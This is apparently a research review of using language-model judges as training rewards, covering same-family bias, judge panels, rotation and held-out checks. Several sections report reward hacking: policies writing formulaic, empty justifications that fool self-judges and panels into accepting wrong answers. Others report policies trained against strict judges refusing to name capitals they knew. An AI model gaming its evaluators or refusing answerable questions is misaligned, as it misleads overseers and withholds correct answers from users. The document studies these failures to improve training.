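Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, optimised a prompt and left the model's weights alone. The prompt asks a model facing an everyday moral dilemma to name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the outcome, trace the consequences, state what is uncertain and then decide. In each round, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered ten dilemmas and a judge counted the stakeholders ($s$) and the stated uncertainties ($u$) in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the answers and the counts, diagnosed what was missing and rewrote the prompt. The loss for one answer was

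$$\max(0,\,4-s)+\max(0,\,2-u)$$

An answer with three stakeholders and two uncertainties has a loss of 1. With four or more stakeholders and two or more uncertainties, the loss is 0.

The researchers ran this loop twice, once with Haiku judging its own answers and once with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast judging them. Four models then answered 100 dilemmas with each of the resulting prompts, and both judges counted the stakeholders in each answer. The table shows Haiku's average count minus Grok's on the same answers.

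| Model that wrote the answers | Gap with the Haiku-trained prompt | Gap with the Grok-trained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.80 | +0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.57 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.51 | +0.51 |

Cooper and Velásquez think that an optimiser with a related judge learns that judge's family's reading of the rubric as well as the rubric. Suppose one judge counts "the wider community" as a stakeholder and another doesn't. An optimiser given only the first judge's counts can raise them by prompting for such entries, which the second judge won't count. They argue that an unrelated judge gives a signal closer to what the rubric specifies.

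However, the two judges in the table are also the two training judges. A prompt tuned to either judge should score better with that judge, whatever the model families involved. That alone would narrow the gap in the second column. The −0.21 means the Grok judge counted more stakeholders in Grok's own answers than Haiku did, so one judge's reading may just have replaced the other's. Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge the overlap and limit their claim accordingly. Counts from a judge not used to train either prompt would have been more informative.

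A rough calculation suggests that the Haiku run widened the gap between the two judges' counts. With the original prompt, Haiku counted 5.01 stakeholders in Grok's answers and 5.66 in Sonnet's, an average of about 5.34. Grok counted an average of 5.13 for the same two models, though on only 30 of the 100 dilemmas, so the original gap was perhaps 0.2. The average gap for these two models was 0.54 with the Haiku-trained prompt and 0.15 with the Grok-trained one.

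Both judges, including Haiku, counted more stakeholders, the paper's main measure, with the Grok-trained prompt than with the Haiku-trained prompt. This held for all four models, and the answers were also shorter. But the Grok-trained prompt calls for at least six affected parties, while the Haiku-trained prompt calls for five. It also includes instructions to consider future generations and to write one sharp sentence about each stake. Such instructions would raise the count and shorten the answers regardless of which judge was used in training.

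The judges may have had little influence on those instructions. In both runs the loss began at 0.1, meaning one answer in ten fell short by one item, and the first rewrite brought it to zero. It stayed there in the Haiku run and rose again only once in the Grok run. The optimiser therefore had almost nothing to correct, and much of the difference between the prompts could be chance variation in Sonnet's rewriting. The experiment can't rule that out, because it had only one run per judge, with seven rewrites in the Grok run and four in the Haiku run.

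### Four judges for the same reward

In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model's weights and repeated the training with other judges. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about images and text. They first fine-tuned it to reason in short symbolic steps instead of paragraphs. They then trained it with GRPO on groups of 16 answers, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the judge.

This judge never gives an overall mark. For each question it has a reference trace, a step-by-step solution that GPT-5.1 wrote and checked. It counts how many reference steps the policy reproduced, how many of those rest on unsupported claims, and how many of the policy's steps help to reach the solution. Let $c$ be the share of reference steps reproduced, $h$ the share of those that are unsupported, and $v$ the number of useful steps divided by the length of the reference, capped at 1. A correct answer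 in the right format earns

$$0.1 + 0.9\,(1-0.5h) + 0.3\,c\,v$$

plus up to 0.12 for valid extra steps on long problems. For a wrong answer, $0.8c$ replaces the 0.9. Fixed rules control the style. A badly formatted answer loses 1 point instead of gaining 0.1, and each step longer than 15 tokens costs 0.05, up to a total of 0.25.

Suppose a reference has eight steps and the policy's answer is correct. One judge finds seven steps reproduced, all supported, and another finds six, one of them unsupported. If both count eight useful steps, the rewards are 1.26 and 1.15. Neither judge can add points for wording, but stylistic preferences could still affect whether a judge accepts a tersely worded step as a match. When all 16 answers in a group are correct, these decisions and the style rules determine which answers training reinforces.

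In the first of two checks on the judge, Xu and colleagues saved the policy's answers to 1,000 questions before training, after 100 steps and after 200. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored the same answers, and their rewards correlated with the Qwen judge's at 0.937 to 0.948. Some of this agreement arises because every judge used the same reference traces and style rules, and because all judges give high rewards on easy questions. Advantages, which compare only answers to the same question, correlated at 0.884 to 0.903.

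The average rewards show a small difference that grew during training.

| Judge | Before training | After 200 steps | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, the training judge | 0.602 | 0.920 | 0.318 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.267 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.618 | 0.891 | 0.273 |

Scores from the unrelated judges rose about 85% as much as scores from the training judge. The difference could come from a preference that Qwen models share or from quirks of this one judge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini might also score good answers more strictly. Scoring the same answers with another large Qwen model would help separate these explanations.

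In the second check, Xu and colleagues repeated the full 200 steps of training with three other judges. Accuracy, averaged over five sets of test questions, was 61.7% before this stage.

| Training judge | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.2% | 207 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.9% | 213 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 260 |

Replacing the large Qwen judge with one from another family changed accuracy by only 0.3 points in either direction. The judge's size mattered more, as accuracy reached only 63.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the answers averaged 449 tokens. The paper gives no error margins for these runs, so the differences among the four judges in the table may be noise. For tasks like this one, with reference solutions and a capable judge, using a judge from the same family seems to do little harm to accuracy.

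Accuracy doesn't measure whether the policy picked up a judge's style. Length is the only stylistic measure reported for these runs, and differences in length don't match differences in judge family. The policies trained with Qwen3-235B and Gemini wrote answers of nearly equal length, while those trained with the two Qwen judges differed by 77 tokens.

Changing the judge also doesn't remove the GPT family's influence. GPT-5.1 rewrote the examples for the initial fine-tuning and wrote the reference traces, so all four judges rewarded agreement with its way of solving problems. If that introduced a preference for GPT-style solutions, the policy would have acquired it in every run.

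### A Qwen judge checked by DeepSeek

The third case is closer to open-ended writing. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3.5-9B policy plays a caregiver who talks with a simulated dementia patient. The judge is Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model from the same series. It scores each finished dialogue on progress in the care task, the manner of care and the patient's final state, and gives a separate verdict on safety. Two further rewards, for reducing the patient's distress and resistance, come from fixed rules applied to the simulator's labels.

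To test whether the reward had favoured a Qwen style, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen judge score 2,000 dialogues by the trained policy, ten for each of 200 scenarios. The table gives rank correlations, except for safety, where it gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| What the judges scored | Agreement | Average absolute difference, on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
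| *Used in training* | | |
| Safety violations | 0.87 | – |
| Progress on the care task | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Manner of care | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Patient's final state | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| The three scores combined | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| *Used only in evaluation* | | |
| Professional conduct | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Response to the patient's concerns | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Patient-centred communication | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.09 |
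| Authenticity | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Qwen and DeepSeek disagreed about safety in only 47 dialogues. With so few disagreements, a kappa of 0.87 implies that they flagged about 10% of the dialogues on average. Claude Opus 4.7, the judge in the main evaluation, flagged only 2.1% of the trained policy's dialogues in a similar test. The close agreement between Qwen and DeepSeek may therefore not extend to other judges.

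Song and colleagues conclude that the reward doesn't reflect preferences specific to Qwen, and that another training judge would have produced the same ranking. They did not train a second policy to test this. Agreement was lowest on naturalness and authenticity, the two scores that depend most on wording. The reward didn't include those scores, but a preference about wording could still affect the score for manner of care.

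The Qwen judge was slightly more lenient about borderline *elderspeak*, such as calling the patient "dear" or using overly simple phrases, which accounted for 28% of the 200 largest disagreements. The researchers consider the effect small because it changes the score for manner of care by one point out of eight. But their training method converts each kind of score to ranks within a group of ten dialogues, spaced from −1 to +1, and tied dialogues get the average of their ranks. If ten dialogues have equal scores and a strict judge deducts one point from one of them for saying "dear", that dialogue falls from 0 to −1 and the other nine rise to +0.11. A lenient judge leaves all ten at 0, so the policy gets no signal to avoid the word.

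Two judges can also agree after training even though the policy has fully learned a preference that only one of them has. For example, if the Qwen judge adds a point whenever the caregiver opens with a reassuring phrase and DeepSeek doesn't, the judges rank dialogues differently early in training, when only some contain the phrase. Once the policy uses it every time, Qwen adds the same point to every dialogue, and the two rankings match again. The difference between the judges' average scores would still change from before training to after, and Xu and colleagues report that difference at both points. Song and colleagues checked only the final policy, and an absolute difference does not show which judge scored higher.

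If Qwen and DeepSeek both score the reassuring phrase highly, they will agree at every stage of training and their average scores will rise together. Comparing their scores then can't show whether care has improved or the responses only match a bias the judges share, so researchers need human judgments or some other outside measure. Six caregivers and four domain experts compared the trained policy with other systems in 400 pairs of responses and generally preferred it, so training did more than raise the judge's scores. None of the reported human comparisons included a policy trained with a judge from another family.

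Claude's scores favoured the opposite response from the human majority in 24 of the 400 pairs. In some of these, Claude rewarded an explicit care strategy while people preferred a more natural, less structured reply, which hints at what a shared taste might look like.

### The missing direct test

A brief search found no experiment that trains one policy on open-ended writing with matched same-family and cross-family judges, then compares its style with each judge's. The closest is Kim and Choi's judge-swapping experiment, which measured hidden animal preferences instead of style. Their further analysis suggests why a larger judge from the policy's own family failed to pass on its preference. The 8-billion-parameter judges tended to express a favourite animal through lists that affect their own model's preference, with a correlation of about 0.22 whether or not they were related to the small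 policy. But those lists don't necessarily affect the policy in the same way. In one Qwen condition with an unrelated judge, the score differences pushed the policy away from the favoured animal in 13 of 16 runs.

A direct test should therefore include two judges from the policy's own family (its starting model and a sibling) and judges from at least two other families. It also needs a second policy that is unrelated to those first two judges, for the reasons given in the discussion of Wang's design. The tasks could be letters, stories and advice, with no reference answers.

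Researchers could match the judges' skill using pairs of texts from a third model family, where people have already chosen the better text. The judges should use the same rating scale and produce ties about equally often. Some trained models may fail even a basic check. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that trained versions of two open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, no longer reliably preferred a story to a scrambled version of its words when asked which was more creative.

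The main measurement would be the policy's perplexity under each judge throughout training. A fall in perplexity is not enough to show drift toward the judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, every trained version of the two models wrote more predictably than its base version, although its preference for predictable stories as a judge grew by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about 5. The test therefore has to compare policies trained with different judges. Let $\ell_J(\pi)$ be the average log-probability per token that judge $J$ gives to texts by policy $\pi$. If $\pi_R$ trained with a related judge $R$ and $\pi_U$ with an unrelated judge $U$, the drift toward their own judges is

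$$D(R,U) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell_R(\pi_R)-\ell_R(\pi_U)+\ell_U(\pi_U)-\ell_U(\pi_R)\right]$$

Suppose the related judge gives its own policy's texts −0.50 and the other policy's −0.60, while the unrelated judge gives its own policy's texts −1.00 and the other's −1.10. Then $D$ is 0.10. If both policies' texts became more predictable to both judges by 0.2, $D$ would stay the same. A related judge's probabilities may change more with sharpening, so researchers should compare the policies at equal KL divergence from their starting point.

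This value combines the influence of both judges. To test whether a shared family makes the influence stronger, the researchers would train another copy of the policy with a judge $T$ from a third family and compare $D(R,T)$ with $D(U,T)$. If a shared family matters, $D(R,T)$ should be larger. The same should hold for the second policy, where the first two judges exchange roles. Each combination needs several runs with different random seeds.

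Incoherent texts could distort these measurements. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that when Zephyr was pushed toward less predictable stories, too many were too incoherent to meet a minimum standard of quality. A rise in perplexity may therefore mean that the policy's writing has become incoherent, so incoherent texts should be counted separately.

Held-out judges and people would then show whether the policy's writing had improved. The held-out judges should include a relative of each training judge.

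| Whose ratings rise during training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training judge's only | The policy exploits that judge's quirks |
| The training judge's and its relative's | The policy has learned a taste of that family |
| All model judges', but not people's | The policy has learned a taste or exploits a weakness that the models share |
| All model judges' and people's | The writing has improved |

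People would compare texts by the differently trained policies without knowing which judge trained each one. They would need to make many comparisons because a sibling's bonus is probably below 5 points before training. Detecting even a 55% to 45% preference with 80% probability takes about 780 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level.

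## Training against several judges, together or in turn

A developer can also keep the related judge and add others from different families. A preference that only one judge has should then count for less. How much less depends on how the developer combines the verdicts and on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Four ways to combine judges

The reward can be the average of the judges' scores, or it can require all or a majority of the judges to accept the answer. Under rotation, one judge supplies the whole reward for a step or batch, and a different judge supplies it for the next. The table shows the reward for an answer when five judges give true/false verdicts.

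| Judges that accept | Average | All must accept | Majority vote | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a majority vote of five judges, one judge's preference matters only when the other four are evenly split. If all five must accept an answer, any one of them can block it, so a judge that accepted only its own style would impose that style on the policy.

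Rotation is the cheapest arrangement because each answer needs one judge call instead of five. If the training algorithm uses rewards directly, rotation has the same average effect as averaging the scores. Let $r_j(y_i)$ be judge $j$'s score for answer $y_i$, let $\bar r$ be the average over the judges, and pick the judge for each group of answers at random. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_j\left[r_j(y_i) - \text{mean}(r_j)\right] = \bar r(y_i) - \text{mean}(\bar r)$$

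Individual steps are noisier under rotation because each reflects only one judge. The equality also holds only for a single step. If the same judge is used for hundreds of steps, the policy can move a long way toward that judge's preferences before the judge changes.

GRPO breaks the equality because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. If one judge scores each group, the average advantage over $J$ judges is

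$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\frac{r_j(y_i)-\text{mean}(r_j)}{\text{std}(r_j)}$$

Each judge's weight is now inversely proportional to the spread of its scores. For example, judge X might give four answers very different scores, while judge Y gives them all a 6, plus a small bonus to answer D for its phrasing.

| Answer | X's score | Y's score | Advantage when scores are averaged | Average advantage under rotation |
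|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.0 | +1.38 | +0.38 |
| B | 6 | 6.0 | +0.43 | −0.07 |
| C | 4 | 6.0 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| D | 2 | 6.4 | −1.28 | +0.20 |

Averaging the judges' scores makes D much less probable, but rotating the judges makes it more probable, because Y's bonus of 0.4 points counts as a large difference whenever Y is the judge. The distortion is milder with true/false verdicts, where a judge that accepts one answer in eight gets about 1.5 times the weight of one that accepts four. But if the judge whose turn it is gives all eight answers the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from the group, even if the other judges would have disagreed about those answers.

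Scoring every answer with every judge still produces this weighting if each judge's scores are standardised first. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a judge on several kinds of reward, standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, a method from an algorithm called GDPO. Applied to several judges with equal weights, this method would favour the same answers as rotation does on average, but with less noise. A developer who wants judges with larger score differences to count for more should combine the raw scores before standardising, provided the judges use comparable scales.

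### Averaging verdicts from four families

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems without showing the judge the answers. The judge read the policy's solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". When the current policy judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the answer key. Self-judging can work well for a time, at least when the policy writes out its working and has plenty of ability that training can bring out.

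The researchers then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or adding empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to say yes to survey questions regardless of what the questions are about.

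Using an unrelated judge did not reliably prevent the decline. When SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 was the only judge, accuracy also peaked and then fell. Both are unrelated to the Qwen policy, though they may have been weaker judges.

To make the reward harder to exploit, Rentschler and Roberts averaged the policy's own verdict with those of frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. They averaged log-probabilities, which gives a dissenting judge more influence than averaging probabilities would. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. Accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had under self-judging, while the panel's reward kept rising. The reward curve was smoother, but the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

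Showing the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding three judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge could see the correct answer in 10% of its prompts, and declined only slightly at 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these cases anchor what the judge treats as correct, but the frozen parts of a judge can't learn from them, so their effect on the policy's reward may matter more.

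One percent may be enough because log-probabilities have no lower limit. Suppose a stock phrase in a wrong solution raises the reward by 0.1 on an ordinary prompt, but lowers it by 10 when the judge is given the correct answer. If 1% of prompts are of the second kind, the average gain is 0.099 and the average loss is 0.1, so the phrase slightly lowers the average reward. Standard GRPO would shrink these rare, large penalties by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but Rentschler and Roberts only subtract the group's mean.

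### A panel that has to agree

Zhou used a stricter rule, accepting an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it. With this panel as the reward for Qwen3-4B, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41.2% to 73.3% over three runs, while accuracy did not change. The share of correct answers that passed rose only from about 77% to 79%, so by the end the panel accepted wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

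The panel started and ended stricter than the policy judging itself. On the same questions, the policy's false-positive rate as its own judge rose from 65% to 89%, which is 69% of the way to 100%. The panel's rate rose 55% of the way from its own starting point.

A Qwen3-14B judge held out of the reward accepted 56% of the policy's wrong answers before training against the panel and 85% after. When the policy trained on its own verdicts alone, this judge's rate rose only from 57% to 77%. Zhou concludes that training against the panel fooled the held-out judge more. The comparison is loose, because the self-judging figures come from a larger set of questions and from the mildest of the three runs. Such an effect is still plausible, because a panel that must agree rewards only the wrong answers that three different models accept. A fourth model may be more likely to accept those too.

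Requiring judges to agree can still reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from a policy that has not trained against any judge. Zhou had two Qwen judges and a Gemma judge check faulty programs from such a policy. The strictest judge accepted 25.7% of the programs, while all three accepted 16.4%. On the self-trained policy's maths answers, by contrast, adding the Qwen and Gemma judges to the Llama judge lowered acceptance only from 57% to 55%.

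### Why combining verdicts may not be enough

Zhou explains these failures with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal $s$, which stands for how plausible a wrong answer looks. The argument makes three assumptions:

- Judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises.
- Once $s$ is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.
- The rule for combining verdicts is *monotone*, meaning that changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept can never turn the panel's verdict from accept to reject. The panel also accepts whenever every judge does.

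Requiring agreement and taking a majority vote are both monotone rules. To see what happens as plausibility rises, give each judge a random number between 0 and 1 and let it accept when its number is at most $q_i(s)$. If $s$ rises while the random numbers stay the same, some rejections may become acceptances, but no acceptance can become a rejection. The panel's probability of accepting, $h(s)$, therefore can't fall. And since the panel accepts whenever all the judges do,

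$$h(s) \;\ge\; \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If the policy finds wrong answers that each of three judges accepts with probability 0.95, every monotone rule accepts them at least 86% of the time. Rotation has the same weakness, because its acceptance rate is the average of the $q_i(s)$.

A shared signal also makes judges accept the same wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing and half look poor, and each of three judges accepts the convincing ones 90% of the time and the poor ones 10% of the time. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but in this example they do so 36.5% of the time.

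The measurements on the self-judging policy fit this pattern. Before training, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers. Given their individual acceptance rates, that share would have been about 24% if their errors were independent. After training, they unanimously accepted 55%, compared with 47% if their errors were independent. Most of the unanimous errors after training would therefore have occurred even with independent errors, because the individual rates had become so high. On Zhou's account, these rates rose together because training had made the wrong answers more plausible to every judge.

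A panel is safe if at least one judge rejects every wrong answer the policy can produce and the rule lets that judge block them. A judge that commits to its own solution before comparing answers can come close to this on problems it can solve. The mathematics doesn't show that a policy can always find answers that every judge accepts. The argument also doesn't apply to a phrase that one judge likes and another dislikes, because the phrase raises one judge's acceptance rate and lowers the other's.

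### Five judges with the same doubt

Judges on a panel can also share mistakes about correct answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained against strict judges stopped naming the capitals of former states. One reward in these experiments came from a majority vote of all five judges. The researchers collected the votes on the untrained policies' answers once and used them as a fixed key. They set the judges' thresholds so that the majority accepted 35% of those answers, matching the strictest single judges.

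The vote was more accurate than any individual judge. It ranked a correct answer from the Qwen policy above a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 90–94% for the individual judges. For the Llama policy's answers, the figures were 90% for the vote and 82–87% for the individual judges. Yet after training on the vote, the Qwen policy refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it knew, and the Llama policy refused to name 95%.

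The vote didn't help because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance compared four of the judges on PopQA, the collection with the capital questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases, compared with only 17–29% when that judge accepted the answer. The majority therefore rejected eleven of the Qwen policy's twelve correct training answers about former states, and ten of Llama's twelve.

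The strict threshold was also partly responsible. If a share $\rho$ of answers is correct and a grader may accept only a share $A$, it has to reject at least

$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the correct answers, however accurate it is. The Qwen policy was right 65% of the time before training and Llama 83%. A grader that accepts 35% of the answers must therefore reject at least 46% of Qwen's correct answers and 58% of Llama's. A panel can change which correct answers it rejects, but not this minimum.

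Relaxing the threshold might make better use of the vote's accuracy. Yue and Vance also scored answers with a looser vote that accepted about as many wrong answers as single judges at a medium threshold. It rejected 16% of the Qwen policy's correct answers and 30% of Llama's, compared with at least 26% and 41% for the single judges. Of the twelve known answers about former states, it rejected two for Qwen and four for Llama. They did not train on this vote. Policies trained against single judges that rejected two or fewer of the twelve came to refuse at most 12% of the former-state capitals they knew. When the judges rejected four to six, the policies refused 5–65%. The looser vote might therefore keep Qwen answering most of the former-state questions it knows, but the outcome for Llama is hard to predict.

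A judge's mistaken rejections also affect the policy trained against it, and a panel could reduce this effect. When one judge rejected a correct answer about a capital city and another accepted it, policies trained with the rejecting judge refused such questions more often, by 11 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Llama.

### When errors cancel

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a panel can help when its members' errors are partly correlated. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, which here no longer means the share of correct answers, the error in their average score has variance

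$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%. In general, $J$ judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ reduce the variance as much as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges would, so five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

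The researchers then ask what happens when someone draws $K$ answers and picks the one with the highest panel score. If the errors have no unusually heavy tails, and the judges are calibrated to the same scale, the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

apart from any constant bias on that question, where $v$ is the variance of the average error (strictly, an upper limit on its spread). The bound grows slowly with the number of answers. For the five judges above and 32 answers, it is the same as for one judge choosing among 8. A panel thus gives some protection against selection, but more searching can use it up. The bound holds for a fixed source of answers or one whose changes leave the judges calibrated. It does not cover training in which the policy learns to exploit the judges' errors and that calibration fails.

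Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove errors that all the judges share. Three judges might each give an answer 7 points because it deserves 7, or because it deserves 5 and all three overrate it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Disagreement among judges measures only the part of their errors that they don't share, so it can be high when the average is reliable and low when all the judges have the same bias. A rule that subtracts points for disagreement is not always monotone, so Zhou's argument may not apply to it, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges have.

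Their test of finished answers found a modest benefit from combining judges. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and panels drawn from five judges chose one. On 120 test problems, averaging all five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. However, the panel picked a correct solution for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting judges by their error patterns was not detectably better than a simple average. In a separate test, a four-judge panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

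The same reasoning applies to matters of taste. If one of five judges adds a point for a caveat at the start, the average score rises by 0.2. If another judge deducts a point for it, the two cancel. Kim and Choi's experiment showed this kind of cancellation when training on the average of two judges with opposite favourite animals removed most or all of the hidden preference. But if all five judges add a point, the average rises by a full point, whichever families they come from. Mixing families can therefore reduce the influence of one developer's house style, but it can't reduce a preference for confident or well-organised answers if models from all those developers share it.

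Under GRPO, though, dilution works only when the answers also differ in other ways that the panel scores, such as quality. If the answers are otherwise tied, a small bonus has as much effect as a large one, so another judge has to oppose the preference.

The three training experiments with panels show that judges from different families can share blind spots about correctness. None of the experiments measured whether the policy's phrasing moved toward that of any of its judges, so it remains unclear how well a mixed panel keeps a policy from drifting toward a related judge's style.

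### Rotated judges and rotated prompts

A brief search found no experiment comparing a policy trained with rotating judges to one trained with a fixed judge or the average score of several judges. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example, a software library called AgentTune that draws the judge's prompt at random for every call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed prompt. The judge itself stays the same, so this would not remove a preference that it has under every prompt.

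Lyngkhoi and colleagues present prompt rotation as a built-in defence against reward hacking, but give no result for it alongside the description. They intend this judge mainly for evaluating finished systems, because calling it for every training answer would be slow. The paper's main result is a rise from 60% to 69% in exact matches on questions about legal contracts, but this compares an agent before and after training with GRPO and does not measure the effect of rotating prompts.

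Drawing a new judge prompt for every call could add noise in training. Zhou's tests showed that changing the instructions can turn a judge from very strict to very lenient. If two equally good answers in a group are scored with different prompts, the one scored with the more lenient prompt gets the higher advantage. Using one prompt for the whole group would prevent this.

A useful test would train the same policy three ways: with one judge, with the average of several judges' scores, and with the same judges in rotation. The rotated and averaged runs should handle differences between the judges' scales in the same way, since standardisation alone can change the result. The comparison should also count judge calls, because needing fewer of them is rotation's clearest advantage over averaging.

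### Keeping one judge out of the reward

A judge that does not supply the training reward can reveal exploitation that the reward does not show. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a case where the reward from a small Qwen3 judge rose while the score from an outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell.

A developer who already trains against five judges may get more use from a sixth as a check than as an addition to the panel. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, adding the sixth lowers the variance of the panel's average error only from 60% to 58% of a single judge's. If the sixth is kept out of training, it can expose errors that the other five miss.

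A held-out judge fails as a check if it shares the panel's weakness. Zhou's Qwen3-14B was related to both the policy and one member of the panel, and its acceptance rose along with the panel's, so a developer watching its scores would have seen what looked like further improvement. A judge from a family not otherwise used in the training would probably be a better check, although Zhou's self-judging policy also produced errors that convinced Llama and Gemma judges.

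Errors in the held-out judge can also look exactly like a bias shared by the panel. If the held-out judge underrates an answer by one point, every member of the panel will appear to overrate it by one point. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. That condition is hard to meet with two language models. In their tests, the scores of two held-out judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They therefore recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge. Open-ended writing has no exact check, so human ratings would have to take its place.
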